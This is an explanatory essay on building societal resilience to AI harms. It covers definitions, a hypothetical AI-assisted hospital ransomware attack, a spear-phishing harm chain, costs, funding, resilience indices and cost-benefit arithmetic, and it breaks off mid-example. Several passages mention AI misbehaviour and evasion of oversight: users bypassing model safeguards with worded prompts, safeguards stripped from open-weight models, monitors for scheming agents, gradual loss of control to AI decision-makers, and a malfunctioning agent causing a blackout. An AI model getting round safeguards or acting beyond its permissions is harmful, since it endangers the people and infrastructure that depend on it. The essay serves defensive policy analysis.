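# Resilience as a goal for AI safety: accepting costs now so that society can withstand later shocks

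## What does resilience mean when people speak of AI safety?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), resilience means a society's ability to absorb a shock, keep its essential functions, recover and adapt. AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, has mostly worked on the systems themselves: what companies train them to do, what they refuse to do, and who can use them. People who argue for resilience expect some of that work to fail, and they want hospitals, power companies and governments to be ready when it does. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba recalls that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He now sees alignment as one part of what a good outcome requires.

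Society has to give up something now to prepare for a shock that may come in ten years or never. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the preparation would protect people.

In a hypothetical attack on a hospital, a small criminal group uses an AI model to search its remote-access software for flaws. The model finds one that is unpatched, and overnight the group breaks in and encrypts the patient records, laboratory system and surgery schedule. In the morning, doctors cannot look up which drugs their patients take, and ambulances keep arriving. Hospitals are a plausible target. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list them with schools, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended.

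Prevention means stopping a harmful event before it starts. The model's developer could have trained it to refuse the request, the police could have arrested the group a month earlier, or the software vendor could have fixed the flaw. If any of these had worked, the hospital would not have been attacked.

Robustness is the ability to keep working through a disturbance with little or no loss of function. A more robust hospital runs its laboratory and its intensive-care monitors on separate networks, so in the same break-in the intruders reach only the operating schedule.

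Recovery begins once function is lost. Staff switch to paper, send ambulances to a neighbouring hospital and restore the records from offline copies. How quickly they recover depends on how the hospital prepared, and preparation varies a good deal between organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* describes a Fortune 2000 organisation whose continuity plan was to keep the backups of its critical system in the trunk of the system administrator's car.

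Adaptation means changes in society that reduce the harm from an AI capability without making it weaker or less widespread. For example, if a group uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and attack it, other groups can still use that model afterward. Before or after such an attack, hospitals can run similar models against their own software every week and agree to warn each other within hours of an attack, and the health ministry can pay for offline backups in places that cannot afford them.

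Resilience includes absorbing a shock, recovering and adapting. Prevention is separate, though the two can overlap in practice. Weekly scanning, for example, is an adaptation to the spread of a capability, and it may also prevent the next break-in.

### Holling's two kinds of resilience

The concept goes back to the ecologist C. S. Holling. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) complained that ecologists had inherited from physics a habit of studying systems near equilibrium. They asked how constant a population stays, when the more important question was often whether it survives at all. He distinguished stability from resilience. Stability is the ability of a system to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still persist, with the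 same relationships among the parts.

One of Holling's examples is the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It is very rare in most years. When several dry years coincide with an abundance of mature balsam fir, it multiplies rapidly and destroys much of the fir, as had happened six times since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch, which would disappear if the outbreaks stopped. Young fir grows back after each outbreak and feeds later generations of budworm, so the whole community persists. In Holling's account, these wide swings in population make the forest highly resilient.

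Resilience has a limit, which he pictured as the edge of a "domain of attraction". A disturbed system returns to its earlier state unless it is pushed past that edge, in which case it moves toward a different one. Similarly, a ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back unless it goes over the rim. He cited a small crater lake in Italy that stayed at a low level of productivity for more than 1,500 years while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. About 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which subtly altered the flow of water, and the lake changed quickly to a different, nutrient-rich condition.

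Two decades later, *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) recast the distinction as two meanings of "resilience". Engineering resilience is how well a system resists disturbance and how quickly it returns to normal. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system can take before it turns into a different kind of system. The hospital's engineering resilience shows in how many days it takes to get surgery back on schedule. Its ecological resilience is how severe an attack would have to be before the staff resigned, the patients went elsewhere and the building became an outpatient clinic.

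A manager can raise one and lower the other without noticing. Wild herds used to graze the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa heavily for short periods, then let them rest. This held back the lush, productive grasses that grazers prefer and left room for deep-rooted grasses that survive drought. Ranchers put cattle on the land at a steady, moderate density, and for a while output rose. But the productive grasses crowded out the drought-resistant ones, and a drought that the old grassland would have survived could now turn the land into woody scrub more or less permanently.

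Holling concluded that reducing the variability of a living system "inevitably" reduces resilience in the part under control. "Inevitably" is a strong word for evidence that consists of case histories and a comparison of animals. Cold-blooded land animals can survive across a range of about 40 degrees centigrade in internal temperature, cold-blooded aquatic animals across about 30, and warm-blooded animals, which regulate their temperature tightly, across about 20. Holling recognized that birds and mammals do very well despite their narrower range, but they spend ten times the metabolic energy of cold-blooded animals to do so. A more cautious reading is that tight control narrows the margin for error, and that somebody has to keep supplying the resources to maintain it.

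### Counting the loss from a shock

Engineers, earthquake engineers in particular, often combine the depth and the length of a disruption in one figure: the area between normal and actual performance over time. Write Q₀ for normal performance and Q(t) for performance at time t. The loss L, from the shock at time t₀ to full recovery at time t₁, is

L = ∫ [Q₀ − Q(t)] dt, taken from t₀ to t₁.

The smaller L is for a given shock, the more resilient the system. Suppose the attack cuts care at an unprepared hospital to 20% of normal at once, and care then climbs back in a straight line over ten days. The lost area is a triangle, ½ × 0.8 × 10, which comes to four days of normal care. Preparation can make the drop shallower, the recovery faster, or both:

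| Hospital | Care just after the attack | Days to full recovery | Loss, in days of normal care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 20% | 10 | 4 |
| Separate networks | 60% | 10 | 2 |
| Rehearsed restoration | 20% | 5 | 2 |
| Both | 60% | 5 | 1 |

Separate networks and rehearsal each halve the loss, but that single figure doesn't show how far care falls or for how long. An administrator who can afford only one of them needs to know both. Care never falls below 60% of normal with separate networks, but it stays under half for nearly two days with rehearsal alone. If patients start dying when care drops below half, those two days are most of what matters.

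The figure also depends on the hospital recovering fully. If care settles at 70% permanently, the loss grows by 0.3 days every day without limit and passes 100 days within the first year. The area measures engineering resilience, but not how close the hospital came to a point past which it would not have recovered.

### How writers on AI use the word

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the most carefully bounded definition in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to adapt, which means repeatedly identifying and assessing risks, working out responses, putting them in place and checking whether they help. Adaptation takes as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread. It therefore excludes training a model to refuse harmful requests and limiting who can use it, which they call capability-modifying interventions.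 Their adaptive measures range from deterring misuse to compensating its victims, so they include some prevention, as long as it doesn't change the model or restrict who can use it.

By this definition, the hospital's offline backups are an adaptation, and resilience is the ability to see that they were needed. A country with full warehouses but no ability to notice a new threat would count as poorly resilient. That emphasis makes sense when threats keep changing, though it gives little weight to withstanding a shock with the defenses already in place.

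The boundary can be hard to apply. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion post by one of the paper's authors, uses the history of the car, in which road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving are clear cases of society adapting. Crumple zones and airbags are changes to the car, so they look more like safeguards inside a model, yet Bernardi and colleagues mention airbags as a technology that helps adaptation.

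Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, define resilience as the capacity of a system "to withstand and adapt to harm". They contrast it with non-proliferation, a policy of keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands by restricting what AI companies may release. Who carries the burden matters a great deal to them. For example, they want better screening of orders for synthetic biology products. Turning away a dangerous order is prevention in the ordinary sense, because it stops an attack before it starts, but the burden does not fall on AI developers.

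In the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, resilience means the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The word "resist" means that this definition explicitly includes robustness. Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, discusses withstanding and recovering from disruption that AI causes. It focuses less on how companies develop models than on how others deploy them.

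Nora Ammann's *Building Resilience for the Age of Intelligence* goes further by including prevention. It defines resilience as the ability to "prevent, mitigate, learn from, and adapt to adverse events". Ammann works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency on a programme that seeks provable guarantees for safety-critical uses of AI, so her interests range from critical infrastructure to the AI systems themselves. Her episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026), covers both secure code and human oversight of AI.

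Zaremba defines AI resilience most broadly, as the whole "ecosystem approach" to mitigating AI risks so that society can gain the most from the technology. The Foundation's programme has four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of the models, including research on alignment. He says the Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. The total alone doesn't show how much will go to work such as helping a hospital restore its records and how much to studying the inside of AI models.

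The narrower sense of resilience is more useful for judging what to give up for it, because it covers only how a society copes after prevention has failed. A definition that includes both alignment research and hospital backups doesn't help anyone who has to choose between them. Preferring the narrower sense is not an objection to funding alignment research.

Some people use "AI resilience" to mean the resilience of the AI itself. In the Cloud Security Alliance's usage, its purpose is to preserve critical operations and trust in AI-driven decisions, and resilience programmes aim to anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. These verbs are almost the same as in the definitions above, but they apply to a firm and its AI systems. Suppose the hospital buys an AI assistant for sorting emergency patients that resists tampering and rarely crashes. The assistant is resilient, but if after five years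 no nurse remembers how to sort patients without it, the hospital has become more fragile. A less reliable assistant might have kept the nurses in practice. The criminals' model may also be extremely dependable, which does not make the hospital any safer.

### Returning to normal, or changing

If the staff restore every system exactly as it was before the attack, the recovery is complete by the area measure, but the flaw in the remote-access software is back as well.

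Defining resilience as a return to an earlier state has a weakness, because a system can be resilient in a bad condition. Holling's wording, with its "same relationships", does not fully avoid this problem. He observed that people have found it extremely hard to drive crop pests to extinction, and he attributed this to the pests' high resilience. The African scrubland is also hard to change. A corrupt agency that survives every scandal is highly resilient in the ecological sense.

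The ethicist Evelyn Tauchnitz (2026), in *Resilience in the AI Era Takes Two Forms*, distinguishes adaptive coping from resilience that enables agency, meaning people's power to act on the conditions they live in. She thinks both are necessary but warns that too much coping can erode "moral clarity and action". For example, a public that learns to cope well with fake videos may stop demanding that anyone act against them.

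Change can also leave people better off than before. Bernardi and colleagues point out that workers who lose their jobs to AI could in principle receive more in compensation than they used to earn. On the hospital graph, the line would then end above its starting level. A measure of distance from the old normal is poorly suited to counting that as an improvement.

Part of the tension goes away if resilience requires essential functions to last but lets the arrangements that deliver them change. A hospital, for example, must keep treating patients but can replace its old software. Deciding which functions are essential is still a political question. Emergency care is an easy case, but reasonable people will disagree about whether a society should preserve a particular profession or replace it and support the people who worked in it, and the word "resilience" does not settle that disagreement.

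### What people can give up now

The most obvious cost of resilience is money, which pays for offline backups, spare generators, people to repair old software, and the less visible ability to notice new threats.

Resilience can also require giving up some efficiency. Resilient systems usually contain slack: spare capacity, stock, time or staff that nobody needs on an ordinary day. Networks that do not share equipment cost more to run, and nurses who are practising on paper forms are not seeing patients. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's point that in complex, tightly connected systems with little slack, people may be unable even to understand an error, much less respond to it. The ranchers refused to give up efficiency on their grassland because, before the drought, the drought-resistant grasses looked like a waste of ground.

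People can also give up speed in developing or adopting AI. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access to a new model step by step, to give others time to adapt. A hospital can likewise decide on its own to wait a year before letting an AI agent run the operating schedule. Jackson draws a comparison with marathon runners, who train for endurance as well as pace. He argues that firms and nations should aim for net benefit, which is what remains of a technology's gains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

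The most uncomfortable sacrifice is accepting small harms. From the 1950s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide against the budworm, which protected the paper industry for a time but, in Holling's diagnosis, left the forest open to a worse outbreak than anyone had seen. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued generally for trial and error on related grounds, and Jackson suggests that today's minor AI incidents could be a good sign if they mean that users are learning. For the hospital, the sacrifice might be a yearly drill in which it switches off the records system for a morning. Some patients would wait longer than they should, but the staff would find out which wards no longer have paper forms.

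## What would make a society resilient to AI, and how can that be measured?

A hospital can run a drill to learn which wards have no paper forms. A national government has a harder choice, because it could spend the same money on screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing old software at water companies or retraining office workers, and no single drill covers all three. It first needs to know at what point each measure would help. Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to work this out by dividing the path from a new AI capability to serious harm into five steps.

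### From a new capability to serious harm

An example is spear phishing against a company that makes weapons. Spear phishing means sending deceptive emails written to fool one particular person.

1. Development: an AI company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing, personal messages.
2. Diffusion: the model becomes available to many users, including a cybercriminal.
3. Use: the cybercriminal has the model write spear-phishing emails to the manufacturer's staff.
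4. Initial harm: an employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's confidential files.
5. Impact: the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result.

Capability-modifying interventions, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, act on development and diffusion. Adaptive interventions act on the last three steps, and Bernardi and colleagues divide them into avoidance, defence and remedy.

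Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its staff's names and contact details off the internet, so the criminal doesn't know whom to write to. The state can threaten punishment, which deters people only if they expect the state to carry it out.

Defence makes the emails less likely to work once the criminal has sent them. The manufacturer can train its staff to spot them and install software that flags suspicious messages. It can also allow only a few people to open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

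Remedy limits the damage after the theft. The manufacturer can plant false documents among the real ones, so the buyer cannot be sure which design works. The government can make working for the foreign state less attractive to engineers, because a buyer often needs their know-how to use the documents.

Remedies act late in the chain, but people usually have to spend money or effort on them early. Someone has to write the false documents before the break-in, keep them plausible, and make sure the company's own engineers never build from them. Someone also has to install backup generators and rehearse plans for restarting a power grid before an outage.

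Because harm has to pass through every step, the effects of the measures multiply. Suppose criminals make 40 serious attempts on an industry each year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is 40 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $20 million a year. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the damage, the loss falls to 20 × 0.05 × $2.5 million, or $2.5 million. But if cheaper models then let criminals make eight times as many attempts, the loss returns to $20 million, so a society can adapt well and still be no safer than before. The calculation also leaves out criminals changing their approach. For example, those who cannot find the manufacturer's staff may write to its suppliers instead.

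The framework helps people think of measures but does not rank them, and Bernardi and colleagues don't assess the merits of those they list. They also apply it to election manipulation, where the most drastic remedy is to hold the vote again, and to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. It fits loss of control least well, because remedies such as having government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles only work if the agencies still have the power to do so.

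### Why not stop the harm at its source?

Decoy documents are needed because AI companies can't reliably keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why they can't.

The number of AI developers keeps growing. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By one estimate, 29 organisations have now trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. A regulator that watches everyone above a fixed level of capability would therefore have to watch more and more small organisations, and someday perhaps private citizens.

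Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without them. The French company Mistral has done this so that users can test and refine their own moderation. Small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and users of closed models can often bypass them with carefully worded prompts. Models also leak. Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

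Finally, these interventions block good uses along with bad ones. A model without virology knowledge is less useful to bioterrorists, but also to students and vaccine researchers.

The argument from cost is strong for capabilities that are a few years old and weaker for the newest ones, which only a few companies can afford to build. The argument that restrictions hinder good uses applies to adaptation as well, since screening DNA orders and requiring approvals slow down honest biologists and engineers. Adaptation may still be the better choice, but somebody has to compare the two burdens case by case. All three reasons show that restrictions on models leave some risk, but not that adaptation can deal with it.

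Because AI capabilities keep changing, society has to choose its measures repeatedly. Bernardi and colleagues describe this capacity to adapt as a three-step cycle. For example, the arms manufacturer's security team might first learn from a developer's pre-release tests that a new model writes unusually good phishing emails. It then compares staff training with a stricter approval rule. Finally, it introduces one of them and sends staff fake phishing emails to see how many still click.

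The cycle can stall even when people know what to do. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. The link between AI and a particular harm is often harder to trace than that between cigarettes and lung cancer, so people may take even longer to agree that there is a problem.

### What the measures cost

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts resilience measures by the four verbs in its definition of resilience: resist, absorb, recover and adapt. Its measures against a biological attack, for example, include screening of DNA orders, early detection networks, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, and stronger international rules.

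In DNA synthesis screening, a company that sells custom-made DNA to laboratories compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. The supplier pays for software and for staff to investigate alarms, and researchers lose time when a harmless order sets one off. A supplier that screens may also lose business to suppliers that don't, and a buyer determined to get a dangerous sequence will look for those suppliers.

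In cybersecurity, AI is making software flaws easier to find. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google, foiled attempts to exploit a software vulnerability in 2025. To fix a flaw, someone still has to test the patch, choose when to take the system offline, and sometimes replace equipment that its maker no longer supports. A list of 500 flaws is little help to a small water company with one technician. Zaremba expects the OpenAI Foundation to put significant resources into such organisations, which will struggle to deploy new defences as quickly as large companies. The US defence research agency DARPA is trying to remove some of the flaws with a programme to translate old code from the language C into Rust, which would eliminate a common class of memory errors.

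Manual fallbacks protect against the failure of AI systems themselves. Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep the ability to run their systems without AI, for example with older control systems or alternative communications. He accepts that these are less efficient and cost real money to maintain alongside the automation, but doesn't estimate how much. Staffing is an easily overlooked part of that cost. Companies often automate a task so that they no longer have to employ people who can do it by hand. A working fallback requires keeping some of those people and having them practice regularly, which reduces the savings from automation.

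Limits on AI agents, systems that take actions by themselves, are less of a burden on most days. Jackson gives the example of an agent that mistakenly enters thousands of orders for a part when the firm wanted one. An agent that places an order every second would place 3,600 in an hour. With a limit of 20 orders an hour, the firm would have at most 20 to cancel after that hour. But if a real shortage forces the firm to place 100 orders quickly, it has to wait five hours or find someone who can lift the limit. Narrower permissions cause similar delays, because people have to step in whenever the agent needs something it cannot access.

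Incident reporting is inexpensive, but it can damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to others who avoid the same mistake. Voluntary reporting will therefore tend to miss the most embarrassing cases. Several large AI developers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to tell whether the code helps resilience. Jackson suggests also collecting reports from the public, modelled on the American "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism, though he admits that the information people sent to that campaign had limited accuracy.

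For jobs, the measures Bengio and colleagues list are mostly familiar parts of the welfare state: monitoring which occupations are at risk, unemployment insurance, retraining and lifelong learning. Taxpayers and employers pay for them, and workers give up months of their time. Retraining can also fail if AI takes over the new occupation too.

### Who would have to act

Jackson assigns tasks at five levels, from individuals to the national government. An example helps show why he wants all of them. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to manage its electricity use, the agent malfunctions, and the swings in demand knock out power across a region. The outage resembles one caused by a storm, but instead of clearing fallen trees, someone has to find and stop the system causing the instability, then clean up the power company's own records and software.

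The firm has the first chance to stop it, by limiting the agent's permissions, watching for behaviour that doesn't fit the agent's role, and installing a switch that halts the agent. If the firm has done none of this, the grid operator needs to be able to identify and block traffic from AI agents.

The agent may be running in a data centre that many companies share. Jackson points out that operators find it hard to pick out one customer's misbehaving system. Unless they have built tools for this in advance, they may have to choose between letting the agent run and disconnecting everyone, possibly including another critical service.

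Local emergency managers face a legal problem as well as a technical one. They clearly have the authority to cut power to a burning building, but it is much less clear whether they may disconnect a data centre because they suspect an AI agent inside it is causing a blackout. Jackson wants states and cities to settle such questions beforehand, so that they don't have to negotiate with several companies while the damage spreads.

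Residents can also prepare by keeping what they need to get through a few days without help. If they let an AI agent manage their money, they can keep a second bank account that it cannot access. The national government should investigate incidents credibly and set liability and insurance rules that give firms a reason to prepare. Some incidents may be too large for private insurers to cover.

Because these measures support one another, everyone also has an excuse to wait for others to act. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worried that firms in connected industries would hold back on security because a less careful firm could still expose them to harm. Jackson expects the same "weakest-link" problem with AI. A firm that limits its own agents still loses power when another firm doesn't limit its agents.

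Jackson's argument about net benefit also implies that resilience gives a country a competitive advantage. That may persuade governments that care little about safety. It is less persuasive for measures like disease surveillance, because a country that detects an outbreak early also protects its rivals.

### Does any of it work?

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". They consider some measures relatively mature, such as plans for responding to a cyberattack, and others still at an early stage, such as software that detects AI-generated content. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness against AI-related harms.

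Better evidence comes from research on disasters, climate, health and business, which suggests that resilience measures can make systems less vulnerable to technological failures and improve recovery. The examples in the International AI Safety Report come from this kind of experience with threats that didn't involve AI. Such evidence should apply well where AI mainly makes an old attack more common. An offline backup, for example, restores a hospital's records whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code. The evidence applies less well to threats that depend on people's judgement. Teaching staff to look for clumsy grammar in phishing emails is of little use once a model writes them.

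Some defensive tools could also help attackers. Both sides can use software that finds security flaws, so its effect on the offence-defence balance depends on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that, in biology, attackers already have the advantage and AI may increase it.

Better evidence is possible for some measures. A company can train a random half of its staff and compare how many people in each half click on a fake phishing email. A government can send harmless test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many they stop. But it cannot run such a trial on its response to an engineered pandemic, so the evidence for the worst shocks will always be indirect.

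### Who is paying

The OpenAI Foundation made the largest pledge, $25 billion, in October 2025. That sum covers both AI resilience and life sciences, and the Foundation has not published a split. Newsday noted that when the Foundation announced its first grants after the pledge, it hadn't said how quickly it would give out the money. Its chair said in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion that year across its programmes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*, a Russian-language article that relays Reuters, reports that the Foundation has also promised $250 million for workers and economies that AI disrupts.

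The grants so far are much smaller, although they have grown quickly from about $7.6 million in 2024. Many have gone to other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the fund gave community organisations $50 million in its first two rounds. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published on 1 October, says another 163 nonprofits will share $50 million. Some of this may help people adapt to AI, but funding a local newspaper or arts group is very different from funding a hospital's backups.

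The public figure for the resilience programme itself is still the $130 million or more in grants that Zaremba described as nearly final, without naming the recipients. At the start of October 2026, his essay was the latest news about the programme linked from the OpenAI Foundation's home page. Even if all the grants have since been paid, they amount to about half a percent of the $25 billion.

Public programmes are smaller. The UK government's AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects that protect societal systems. The institute's fund for alignment research has raised more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In the United States, DARPA funds the work on old code and has run a competition for AI systems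 that secure critical software.

Industry has some smaller funds. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund for work such as marking AI-generated media and educating the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. One is developing a detector for biological threats, but another is building monitors for scheming AI agents, so only part of this money is for societal resilience in the narrower sense.

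For comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap partly to incentives, because everyone shares the benefits of resilience and AI developers bear only some of the costs when things go wrong. Climate policy has gone further. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. This shows that governments can come to treat adaptation as a normal part of the budget, though the figure is not a target for AI, since the right share depends on how well prevention works.

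### Scoring countries and companies

A country's spending on resilience doesn't show how resilient it is. Asking people how prepared their country is measures their confidence, which can be high in places that have simply been lucky. The World Economic Forum, for example, asked 409 respondents from 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

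Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose to use indicators instead. They first define what they want to measure, then choose observable figures to stand in for it. They have three categories:

- Vulnerability means background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. For cyber risks, it could include how heavily a country relies on digital services. For biological risks, it could include population density and the health of the population.
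- Coping capacity means the resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it, such as cybersecurity professionals, emergency services and medical stockpiles.
- Adaptive capacity means policies that reduce risk over the medium and long term, such as security standards or screening of DNA orders. It includes the capacity to transform, for example by using AI to predict attacks or to monitor outbreaks.

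Gandhi and colleagues tried this on Australia, using public data. They found room for improvement in stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies, in preparedness training, and in how well government bodies follow basic cybersecurity practice. They did not give the country a score, and they could not say whether its performance was good enough, because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no comparable results for other countries. They often had trouble finding up-to-date figures, and found no cybersecurity index that published usable detail.

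Some of the indicators are also ambiguous. Gandhi and colleagues suggest measuring vulnerability by the number and severity of cyberattacks, but a country that gets better at detecting attacks will record more of them and look more vulnerable. They also suggest estimating the supply of cybersecurity professionals from the number of users on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. But most programmers are not security specialists, and those who are may work for employers abroad.

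Combining indicators into one score would add another problem, because an average lets strength in one area offset a weakness in another that may decide the outcome of a real emergency. If a country scores 0.9 out of 1 for detecting attacks, 0.9 for having clear legal authority to respond and 0.1 for restoring systems, its average is 0.63. If recovery needs all three, multiplying the scores is closer to the truth, and the result is 0.08.

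*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. It assesses how a company's decisions affect everyone else's resilience, which can differ from how well the company protects itself. Its example is a tobacco company, which can be very resilient to recessions. The adapted framework has 16 indicators: four for vulnerability, such as how much authority agents have; four for coping, such as the ability to halt an agent; and eight for adaptive capacity, such as outside testing and public incident reports.

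As a trial, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public documents from Microsoft for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. Coverage was strongest where resilience fits the company's product strategy, such as security products and identity controls for agents, and weaker where a commitment could hurt business, such as duties to shut agents down in an emergency or to compensate people harmed by them. The keyword counts would have been misleading without a close reading. Risk thresholds produced more matching passages than almost any other topic, yet firm red lines were among the things they found lacking.

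They state that this measures what Microsoft discloses. A company may do more than it publishes, or publish commitments that it doesn't keep. They haven't yet tested whether independent readers would classify the passages the same way, or whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents, but they propose both as future research. Until someone tests the link between coverage and incidents, a good profile mainly shows that a company's documents discuss the right subjects.

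### Testing the scores

An index of resilience is a forecast of how a country or company will cope with a shock, and nobody can check the forecast until a shock comes. Suppose one person thinks a high score predicts a fast recovery and another thinks the score is meaningless. Both expect a period without a crisis to look the same, so even a long quiet period is no evidence for the index.

Researchers can learn only a little about an index's accuracy from a single shock. If a country that scores 80 recovers in five days and one that scores 60 takes fifteen, the index may be right, or the first country may have had a milder attack. Researchers would need to compare many shocks to separate the two explanations. They would also need to weight the indicators correctly, which is hard with few past shocks to learn from. Scores can become even less reliable if donors or investors start to reward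 high ones, because governments and companies will then improve whatever the index counts, whether or not that makes society more resilient.

Real shocks also reveal connections that indicators miss. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. An assessment of the airports alone could have found them well prepared.

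Exercises and stress tests can supply some of this evidence without waiting for a disaster. In a stress test, analysts choose a shock of a given size and work out, often with a model, which parts of a system would fail. In an exercise, the people who would have to respond act out their response. For the regional blackout, an exercise could bring together the grid operator, the data centre, the firm that runs the agent and the local emergency managers. Observers would time how long the group takes to identify the agent, find someone with the authority to disconnect it, and restore power by hand. These times are more informative than an indicator that records only whether a response plan exists.

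Jackson recommends that states and cities extend their exercises to AI incidents. They would get the most from these exercises by publishing the results, including the poor ones, so that researchers can check whether places that score well actually respond faster. Exercises are limited because their organisers choose the shock, and tend to test failures they have already imagined, at a time when the right people are available. Many of the accidents Perrow studied began with two small failures that interacted in a way nobody had thought of, and those are the hardest to write into an exercise.

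## When is a cost paid now worth the protection it buys?

An exercise may show a government that it needs a quicker way to restart the power grid, but not how much it should pay for one. The simplest test compares the yearly cost of a measure with the loss it prevents in an average year. Write p for the chance of the shock in any one year, L for the loss if it comes, and e for the share of that loss which the measure averts. Spending c a year pays if

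c < p × L × e.

Suppose a shock with a 2% yearly chance would cost a country 20% of its gross domestic product (GDP), and a programme of backups, spare equipment and drills would prevent a quarter of that loss. The country should pay at most 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.1%, of GDP a year for the programme. In the United States, where GDP per person is around $85,000, that is about $85 per person a year.

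Some measures cost money once and then protect for years, such as replacing a water company's old software. The most worth paying up front is the yearly benefit divided by the sum of the discount rate and the depreciation rate. The discount rate is how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait for it, and the depreciation rate is how fast the protection wears out. With a yearly benefit of 0.1% of GDP, a discount rate of 3% and depreciation of 5%, the ceiling is 0.1% ÷ 0.08, or 1.25% of GDP. The Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig used a more refined version of this calculation in the 1950s to work out how high sea dikes should be. AI may be a harder case than the sea because attackers change their methods. If protection wears out at 30% a year, the ceiling falls to about 0.3% of GDP.

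The weakest number in the formula is usually p. If 2% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the ceiling moves with it:

| Yearly chance of the shock | Most worth paying each year | Most worth paying once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.01% of GDP | 0.125% of GDP |
| 2% | 0.1% of GDP | 1.25% of GDP |
| 20% | 1% of GDP | 12.5% of GDP |

A government that thinks these three chances equally likely should use their average, 7.4%, and pay up to 0.37% of GDP a year. That is nearly four times the ceiling for the middle value, because the highest estimate pulls up the average, even though there is little evidence for it. If the government gives the 20% figure only a one-in-twenty chance of being right, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the ceiling falls to about 0.1%. A decade without a shock would be some evidence against the 20% figure, since at that rate a country would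 get through ten years without one only 11% of the time. But ten quiet years with weak AI models are not good evidence about the next ten with stronger ones.

It's often easier to work out how high p has to be than to estimate p itself. With the same loss and effectiveness, a programme that costs 0.02% of GDP a year is worth funding if the yearly chance is above 0.4%, so people who disagree about whether that chance is 1% or 10% can still agree to fund the programme.

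The formula also counts a dollar lost in a disaster the same as a dollar spent in an ordinary year, but most people would rather have an extra dollar when they are poor. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Under that assumption, the ceiling in the example rises from 0.1% to about 0.15% of GDP.

### Average growth and typical growth

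The comparison is harder when losses compound. Society A grows 3% in a normal year and has a 2% chance each year of a shock that halves its wealth. Society B faces the same shocks but has prepared for them, so it would lose only a fifth of its wealth. The preparation slows its growth to 2.3% in a normal year.

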